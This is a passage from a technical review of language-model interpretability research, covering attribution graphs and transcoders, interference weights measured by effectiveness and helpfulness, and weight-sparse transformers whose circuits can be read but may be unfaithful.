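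The feed-forward layers are still nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues replace these layers' neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the layers' outputs with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Each feature has a single reading vector and no gate. It outputs its pre-activation if that is above a threshold and zero otherwise, and it can write to the output of every later feed-forward layer.

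On one prompt, the direct connection between two features is now simple:

> edge = activation of the earlier feature × virtual weight to the later feature

The virtual weight here covers every route that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. It includes the prompt's attention shares and normalisation as factors, so it is fixed only for that prompt. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of the edges into it, so an edge is a contribution in the same sense as for the two-input ReLU neuron at the beginning.

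The features and edges form an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other paths carry the rough size of the sum. Together, the paths promote 95.

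To test this, the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the final 6. The path for the last digit failed, but the paths for the rough size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as we would expect if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. However, reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

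They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, deleting every feature in each graph and measuring how the later features changed. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The agreement is good but imperfect, and the experiments held attention fixed, as the graphs do. Under those conditions a direct edge is almost guaranteed to pass, so the test is more informative about whether effects spread correctly over several steps.

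One layer after a change, the replacement model and the real model had responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that holding the normalisation fixed is one reason the effects in the replacement model are the wrong size.

### What the substitute model changes

An explanation that uses a transcoder describes a substitute for the original network. In an 18-layer research model, the substitute with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. For each graph, the researchers add constants equal to the difference between the real outputs and the transcoder's, which makes the result exact for that prompt. But these constants have no incoming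 edges, so nobody can trace where they came from.

In one case, the model refused a prompt that used scrambled spelling to request malware. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error constants, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

An edge can also skip steps that the real network takes. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the country that goes with Copenhagen, by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. This second graph is much easier to read, but if the real model repeatedly amplifies "Copenhagen", the graph leaves that out.

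Arora and colleagues trace the model's own neurons, as in their verb circuit, so they don't need the substitute. The gates are still there, though, and the linear step that replaces each one is correct only for the sentence being analyzed.

### Missing reasons for attention

Holding attention fixed makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, from which we learn little more than that "Sally" was in the text.

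The graph doesn't show the important step, how attention found "Sally", because the attention pattern was an input to the calculation. Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads in small transformers. These heads find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. Such a head would find the first "Aunt" and copy "Sally".

The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It traces the model's answer, "B", to features on the "B" in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945, the year next to that "B", was correct. Experiments suggested that features for correct answers are crucial because they guide attention, but the researchers describe much of their explanation as conjecture.

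*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. An attention score multiplies the streams at two tokens, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. For Aunt Sally, one useful pair would be a feature for "Aunt" at the current token and a feature for "comes after Aunt" at "Sally". The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, which makes these graphs harder to search.

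Graphs that contain only active features also omit the features that the model suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote refusing to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to pick the relevant features from tens of millions of inactive ones.

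### Averaging over many prompts

A graph for one prompt can't show which connections matter in general. The fixed virtual weights between features apply to every prompt, but many large ones have no effect because the two features never fire on the same text. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

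Ameisen and colleagues therefore combine each virtual weight with data on when the features are active. Let V be the virtual weight through the stream, s the earlier feature's activation and t the later one's. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, averages the earlier feature's contribution over many tokens, counting it as zero wherever the later feature is off:

> ERA = V × average of (s where t > 0, otherwise 0)

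The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active, since weak activations often have unclear meanings:

> TWERA = V × (average of s × t) / (average of t)

Suppose that on a dataset of four tokens, the later feature's activations are 1, 9, 0 and 0, and the earlier feature's are 4, 2, 0 and 0. With a virtual weight of 0.5, ERA is 0.5 × (4 + 2) / 4 = 0.75, and TWERA is 0.5 × (4 × 1 + 2 × 9) / (1 + 9) = 1.1. The table compares this pair with three others that have the same later feature.

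| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active with the later feature | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Never active with it, for unrelated reasons | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Never active with it, because it switches it off | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation of 200 on the first two tokens | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |

Both measures correctly discard the unrelated connection with a weight of 3. They also discard the inhibitory connection, which might be essential. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so an average over their shared activity is zero. Both measures would therefore also have trouble with the "can't answer" features, even though they average over many prompts.

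The last row has another problem, because its virtual weight is tiny but its averages are the highest in the table. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the measure does much more than filter out useless large weights. Still, sorting by TWERA made the game feature's connections more interpretable. Another feature for names of games and one for Ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out.

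TWERA divides by the later feature's average activation. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs to a single later feature, but it matters when comparing one feature's effects on several later features, because ERA gives a low score to any later feature that is rarely active. Neither measure includes connections through attention.

For a narrow task, researchers can keep the raw virtual weights and restrict the features instead. Ameisen and colleagues ran prompts for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for sums ending in 5 received input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar features. The circuit for 36 + 59 was one instance of a more general pattern, which the researchers could read from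 fixed weights after leaving out features irrelevant to arithmetic.

### Fixed weights compared with one prompt

Several groups have since built versions of the method for open models, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) used one of these tools to compare a graph for a single prompt with a graph based only on weights. They looked at feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The team completed all". This feature responds to forms of the word "all".

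Some of the strongest connections appeared in both graphs. Two earlier features, one in layer 18 and one in layer 16, had strong connections to the "all" feature in both. The layer 18 feature also responds to "all", and its connection from a feature in layer 0 appeared in both graphs. The prompt's graph contained other connections that depended on the earlier words in the sentence.

The weights and the prompt's graph gave different tokens as the strongest direct inputs to the layer 20 feature. The tokens whose embeddings had the largest weights to the feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. In the graph, the largest contribution came from the embedding of "all" (8.91), followed by the layer 18 feature (8.03). These results are compatible, because "Penh" can have a larger weight than "all" and still contribute nothing to a sentence that doesn't contain it.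 The graph can also include routes through attention, which the product of embedding and reading vector leaves out.

For the layer 18 feature, the weights were a much better guide. Its strongest tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL", and the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 on the prompt, compared with 8.39 from the next strongest source. So the weights explain why the layer 20 feature responds to "all", but only through the layer 18 feature.

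This comparison covers one prompt, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't claim that the shared connections appear in every sentence with "all". Their method, WeightLens, treats a connection between features as meaningful only if its weight is an extreme outlier. It then runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps the tokens that activate the feature. They prefer WeightLens to TWERA, whose scores depend on the dataset used for the averages.

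That check is necessary because a strong outlier can be irrelevant. For instance, one of the strongest connections into a feature for insects that live on plants came from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions. With the check, they could describe 58.8% of the features they examined in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The rest mostly depend on context. In Gemma and Llama, the share dropped in the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones.

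But the check can also reject connections that make sense. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B responds to code that draws plots, and an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. None of these words activates the layer 3 feature on its own. The connection may matter only when the surrounding text is code, and testing this would require running the model on code that contains these words.

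## Large weights with little or harmful effect in a small language model

Many large virtual weights in language models connect units that seem unrelated. It is hard to show that any one of these weights is useless, because it might matter in text that nobody has examined. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by training a transformer small enough that they could test individual weights on its entire training set. They found that one token's largest direct connection only ever made the model's predictions worse.

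An interference weight is a virtual weight between interpretable units that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The weights with the most effect on the output nearly always improved the predictions, and the model could do without most of the others. But so many weights help a little that a person still couldn't read the model with the rest removed.

### Three features in two dimensions

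Interference weights are thought to come from superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a network that squeezes its inputs into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

> h = Wx
>
> x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, and each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

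Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, looked at the same network as a set of connections from every input feature to every output feature. These connections are virtual weights, and multiplying the two matrices gives all of them at once:

> U = WᵀW

Suppose the network has to store three features in two dimensions. It can spread their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

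```
W =   1    -0.5   -0.5
      0     0.87  -0.87
```

To get the weight between two features, multiply the matching entries in their columns and add up the products. For feature 1 with itself this is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. For features 1 and 2 it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The full result is:

```
U =   1    -0.5   -0.5
     -0.5   1     -0.5
     -0.5  -0.5    1
```

The three weights of 1 are enough to copy each feature to its own output. The six weights of −0.5 are by-products of fitting three features into a plane. Removing all six would take three perpendicular directions, but a plane can contain only two, so the network would have to stop representing one of the features.

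These weights do no harm as long as features occur one at a time. If the network has no biases and only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the three pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present with a strength of 1, the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers each feature at half its true strength.

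Olah and colleagues first used 100 features in 20 dimensions. If every direction has a length of 1, the squares of all the entries in U add up to at least 100² / 20 = 500. The useful weights account for 100 of this. The other 9,900 weights therefore have a root mean square of at least 0.2, whatever the directions are.

### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues propose two ways to define interference. One compares each weight with its ideal value, which is roughly what training would choose if it could set every connection between features separately:

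> interference = observed weight − ideal weight

The other deletes the weight and measures the change in loss:

> ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

If ΔL is positive, the weight is useful. If it is zero or negative, the weight is interference.

The definitions give the same result for the weights of −0.5. Their ideal value is zero, and deleting one never makes the output worse when at most two features are present. For example, deleting the weight from feature 2 to output 1 changes nothing when feature 1 or feature 2 occurs alone, and corrects output 1 from 0.5 to 1 when they occur together.

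But an unwanted connection can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that features that often occur together can reinforce each other through their overlap. If a network stores two such features in a single dimension, each with an entry of 0.71 in W, all four virtual weights are 0.5. When both features have a strength of 1, each output is correctly 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. When only one is present, both outputs are 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

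The ideal weight between the two features is still zero, because a network with enough room could get every case right. The whole 0.5 is therefore interference by the first definition. By the second, the weight from feature 2 to output 1 is useful if feature 2 occurs with feature 1 more often than alone, because deleting the weight would halve a correct output.

The first definition can also split one weight into two parts. If the ideal value is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition, but the second counts the whole weight as useful. Turner and colleagues use the second definition because they want to decide which weights to keep.

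### Why size doesn't separate them

In the simplest toy model, a person could find most of the useful weights by looking for large ones. Olah and colleagues had reason to think this would be harder in real models, because in an earlier study of a one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had useful weights and apparently meaningless ones of similar sizes.

They therefore built a second toy model that has to imitate a known set of connections:

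> y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1)

The matrix A connects 128 input features to 128 outputs. The features form eight separate groups of 16, and only about one in ten of the possible connections within each group exists, so there are roughly 205 real connections out of 16,384. The network must reproduce them through a 16-dimensional bottleneck. After training, its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

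Olah and colleagues trained the simpler toy model twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

Olah and colleagues doubt that weights can in general be unmixed mathematically by treating each one as a sum of the separate connections it implements. Suppose a network must double two features, A and B, only one of which is present at a time, and stores them in one dimension as h = A − B. A single weight of 2 gives 2h, from which ReLU(2h) recovers 2A and ReLU(−2h) recovers 2B. Each feature needs a weight of 2, but the weight they share is also 2, rather than their sum of 4.

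In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second toy model and trained a score for each virtual weight. At every training step, their method picks a random number of weights to keep, partly suppresses the lowest-scoring ones, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The trained scores identified the useful weights far better than weight size, ERA or TWERA did. Keeping only the highest-scoring weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them.

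Their version differs from the original in one respect. They had to hold the compressing matrix fixed to reproduce the original behaviour. Their version is also a favourable case for any filter, since only about 1% of the possible connections are real. A language model might need a much larger share of its possible connections.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code.

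They left out normalisation, so the virtual weights don't need rescaling for each text. They also replaced the feed-forward neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features, because neurons tend to be polysemantic. The transcoder is imperfect, so they added its error back on every token to make the expanded model's output match the original's exactly.

The inputs to this expanded model are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 possible positions in the text, which makes 5,120. Multiplying the matrices along each route gives six families of virtual weights:

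| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| From inputs directly to the scores for the next token | 21.0 million |
| From inputs directly to features | 21.0 million |
| From features to the scores for the next token | 16.8 million |
| From inputs through four attention heads to the scores | 83.9 million |
| From inputs through four attention heads to features | 83.9 million |
| Between pairs of inputs, to set where the four heads attend | 104.9 million |
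| Total | 331.4 million |

As in the toy models, changing one of these weights also changes others. For example, the 16.8 million weights that connect each current token directly to each possible next token all come from about 2.1 million learned numbers.

### Completing "ACETYLCHOLINE"

The training text includes some academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" (a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells) by predicting "E" after the token "IN".

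None of the routes to the output has "E" as its first choice. The direct route from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs". Attention gives its highest score to "ely", and the feed-forward layer to "ATION", which would make "ACETYLCHOLINATION". "E" wins because all three routes give it a fairly high score. Made-up numbers show how this can happen:

| Route | "E" | "Mrs" | "ely" | "ATION" |
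|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Attention | 2 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With these totals, "E" would get about 98% of the probability among the four tokens.

Ignoring position, the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it takes probability away from tokens that might be correct. If training could have set this weight separately, nothing in the data would have favored making it large.

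This example doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features, because a token at each end gives the connection a clear meaning. Turner and colleagues believe it is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they delete the weight.

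They estimate effectiveness as the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a weight w that adds to the score of one possible next token, the estimate is:

> effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

Here s is the activation of the unit at the start of the connection, and p is the probability the model assigns to the token at its end. For a direct connection from "IN", s is 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, where a small change in the score hardly changes the probability.

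For these weights, the formula is the same as the Optimal Brain Damage score, with s² × p × (1 − p) as the curvature of the loss. But this formula applies to virtual weights, which nobody can delete one at a time from the original network.

The helpfulness of the same kind of weight has an exact formula:

> helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the token really comes next)]

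Deleting a positive weight lowers its token's score by sw, which shifts probability to all the other tokens. The loss therefore falls if one of them comes next and rises if the weight's own token does.

Suppose "IN" has a weight of 2 to "utions" and a weight of 1 to "E". With made-up probabilities, the averages over the places where "IN" occurs are:

| Quantity | "utions" | "E" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 |
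| Probability that the model gives it | 0.01% | 30% |
| How often it really comes next | Never | 30% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.0002 | 0.105 |
| Helpfulness | −0.00009 | +0.090 |

The weight to "utions" is twice as large but about 500 times less effective. It is also harmful, but only slightly, because the model rarely gives "utions" much probability. The weight to "E" would also be harmful if "E" came next less than 21% of the time while the model still gave it a 30% probability.

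For weights into features, Turner and colleagues calculate what the feature's activation would be without the weight, then trace how that change affects the output. This method detects inhibition that ERA and TWERA miss. For example, if a weight contributes −5 to a feature that would otherwise have an activation of 3, deleting the weight would switch the feature on.

Estimating effectiveness takes little enough compute that Turner and colleagues did it for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is harder to measure because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. It also takes a lot of compute for the three families that don't end at the scores for the next token, so they measured it only for selected weights and random samples.

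### How the measures relate to size

In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. The other top tokens are also capitalised and can plausibly follow "IN". Sorting by helpfulness gives largely the same order.

Weight size was only weakly related to helpfulness for this token. The weights also differ much less in size than in effectiveness. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the highest.

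But large weights can also be informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights are to a Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin many Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights are to tokens such as "European" and "fran". These weights make sense for a Chinese-text feature, and the largest are very helpful. Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but other harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones near the top.

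The largest weights of another feature can suggest the wrong explanation. The feature fires strongly on line breaks in repetitive blocks of code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it responds to position in the document. It also gets position information through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. Their sum never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to fire.

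The most effective direct weights into this feature come from the line break and other kinds of blank space. Attention gives the feature about the same input on all these tokens, indicating that the text is code. Strong negative weights from the other blank spaces keep the feature from firing strongly on them. The line break has only a weak positive weight, which is enough because attention supplies the rest of the input.

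To see whether such cases were typical, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as one would expect. Of the moderately effective weights, some were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. There was no such consistent gap in size between helpful and harmful weights.

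Training can explain this pattern. A harmful weight with a large effect would raise the loss substantially, so training would be likely to change it. A weight like the one to "utions" raises the loss much less, so training is less likely to correct it, especially if the correction would disturb useful connections that share the same 256 entries.

### Removing most of the weights

If interference weights have little effect, deleting them should increase the model's loss only slightly. Turner and colleagues removed the virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model has a loss of 3.38, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 29.4. Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32.

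| Virtual weights removed | Number left | Rise in loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 331 million | 0 | 29.4 |
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 29.4 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 | 29.7 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 | 31.5 |

Removing 85% therefore reduced the model's improvement over uniform guessing by about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level.

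The version with 50 million virtual weights is still 17 times as large as the original transformer, which has only 2.9 million parameters, and it predicts slightly worse. When Turner and colleagues removed 99% of the virtual weights, leaving about as many as the original has parameters, it performed much worse.

### Why the filtered model is still hard to read

To see how much a better way of choosing weights could achieve, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 random weights, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the weights were helpful, and the share was still tens of percent when they counted only those with a statistically clear effect. In a model with 331 million virtual weights, even a method that selected only the helpful ones would leave tens of millions to interpret.

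Most of these weights help very little. The most helpful 2.4% account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping 90% of the total would take about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. That might be worthwhile if all of them were easy to interpret. But these figures are sums of the effects of deleting weights one at a time, and deleting millions together could have a different effect.

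The harmful weights matter even less in total, because their combined harm is about a thirteenth of the combined benefit of the helpful ones. The main obstacle to reading this model is therefore the number of useful weights.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the basis, the set of units between which they calculate the weights. Suppose 2,000 of the model's tokens end words and 2,000 begin new ones, and the model has learned that tokens in the second group often follow tokens in the first. This rule takes four million weights if it is written between individual tokens, and all of them are helpful, so no filter should remove any. It takes only one weight if it is written between two units, "ends a word" and "begins a word".

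In a better basis, most weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few remaining weights would be enough to explain the model. Researchers could then use effectiveness and helpfulness to recognise such a basis, but these measures don't show how to find one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and that the four attention heads probably are too.

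Neurons like those Shone and Dunlap studied are one candidate, but they also have to share the residual stream, so switching to them would not by itself remove interference.

### Can safety researchers ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues think researchers checking whether a model is aligned can probably ignore its interference weights, or at least give them much less attention. They regard these weights as essentially noise that training would remove if possible. They stress that this claim needs serious scrutiny and that they aren't fully convinced of it.

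One reason for doubt is that interference may help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. Suppose a network stores 1,000 other features in directions that overlap slightly with a target feature's direction, so that each has a virtual weight of 0.02 or −0.02 to the target. In ordinary inputs, few of these features are active and their effects mostly cancel. An attacker could change each one by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the target. The changes would add 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 to the target's pre-activation, which could be enough to switch it on.

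*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this idea in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the resistant one.

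The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody knows how to raise or lower superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis could only compare ordinary and attack-resistant versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. Sparse autoencoders reproduced the activations of the resistant versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition but doesn't measure it.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicted the best attack on a small network from its weights. A standard search found nearly the same attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks on image classifiers also had the structure the theory predicts. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

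Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text, which limits how far anyone can rely on them. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is nearly harmless on ordinary text because the other routes outweigh it, but an attacker could look for an unusual input where they don't. A weight that seems safe to leave out of an explanation of the model's normal behaviour could therefore help explain a failure under attack.

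Olah and colleagues suggest that understanding a whole model through its weights may depend on whether interference weights can be ignored. Anthropic's interpretability team produced both the toy model and the one-layer study. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks into parts and fully understanding them, but has since given more priority to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

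## Networks trained or decomposed so that their weights can be read

Turner and colleagues couldn't read even a one-layer language model, because tens of millions of its virtual weights each help a little. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to avoid this problem by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero. Others, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, leave the network as it is and write its weights as a sum of simpler patterns, which a reader then studies instead of the separate weights.

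Both approaches have made parts of small language models readable. But sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and in both approaches a short, readable explanation can leave out much of what the model does.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code in the usual way, except that after each update they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. These models learn to work without the missing connections, whereas pruning a finished network removes connections it has learned to use.

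Which weights are nonzero can change during training. A zero weight is still updated at each step, and it keeps its new value if that value is among the largest in its matrix.

One part of the model is a dense table with a separate weight from each possible current token to each possible next token, or about 4.2 million weights for a vocabulary of 2,048. These weights are easy to interpret because they describe how likely one token is to follow another, and with them in place, the sparse weights can be used for other computations.

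To test whether sparsity helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

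### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model predicts the correct closing mark with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or an entry of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes.

The circuit works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first feed-forward layer write to the residual stream. One signal, D, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, T, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
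2. An attention head in a later layer reads D as its key, which helps determine how much attention a token receives.
3. The same head reads T as its value, which is the information it copies.
4. At the end of the string, the head has a constant positive query. It multiplies the query by each token's key to get the attention scores, so it attends mainly to the opening mark.
5. The head copies T to the last token. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

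Suppose D is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens, the weight from D to the key is 5, and the query is 1. The opening mark then scores 5 and the others score 0, so the opening mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10) = 94% of the attention. If T is 1 and the weight from T to the value is 1, the head outputs 0.94. With output weights of 3 to the double closing mark and −3 to the single one, the head adds 2.8 to the double mark's score and subtracts 2.8 from the single mark's. The double mark then gets over 99% of the probability shared between them.

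With a single opening mark, T is −1 and the same weights produce the opposite answer.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all the training text. This raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output did. They also found that only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Someone might therefore be able to find the circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance. This would be much harder for a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217.

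A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. Zero weights are trivially interpretable, so counting them makes the interpretable share of all weights much larger.

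### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models are inefficient partly because of the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which are better suited to scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones and are unlikely to become as capable as the best models.

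Among sparse models of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They took an ordinary model that was already trained, then trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker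 effect. These two cases suggest that the models represent some things in matching ways, but they don't establish that the ordinary model's weights form the same circuit.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the ordinary model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they didn't match what the full model was doing.

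In the most striking test, Drori turned a pronoun task into a nonsense one. A prompt such as "when Leo ran," should normally continue with "he", and one about Rita with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. Nothing in training should have taught the model this rule, so the search probably created the behaviour by choosing what to delete.

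For example, suppose four nodes add 4, −6, 3 and −2 to the score for "is", for a total of −1. If we delete the second and fourth, the total becomes 7, and the model is now very likely to predict a word it would normally be unlikely to predict. The two remaining nodes are both part of the original model, but it never uses them without the other two.

Some parts also worked differently in the circuit than in the full model. One attention head attended back to the person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over all tokens in the circuit, which still worked because the values it copied were large only at names. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

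Drori also tested circuits on prompts unlike those used to find them. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The prompts used in the search all had one male and one female name, so a circuit could solve them by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. But many of the 77 searches that reached a low enough loss produced circuits that nearly always failed on these prompts.

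Drori concludes that the search method is flawed but does not fault sparse training. Part of the problem may also be that Drori set deleted activations to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but circuits that used them needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

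Normalisation can also make a circuit look better than it is. Deleting most of the model shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation layer magnifies whatever is left. Holding the normalisation at its original values led to much larger circuits. These circuits worked better on the same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this change alone doesn't solve the problem.

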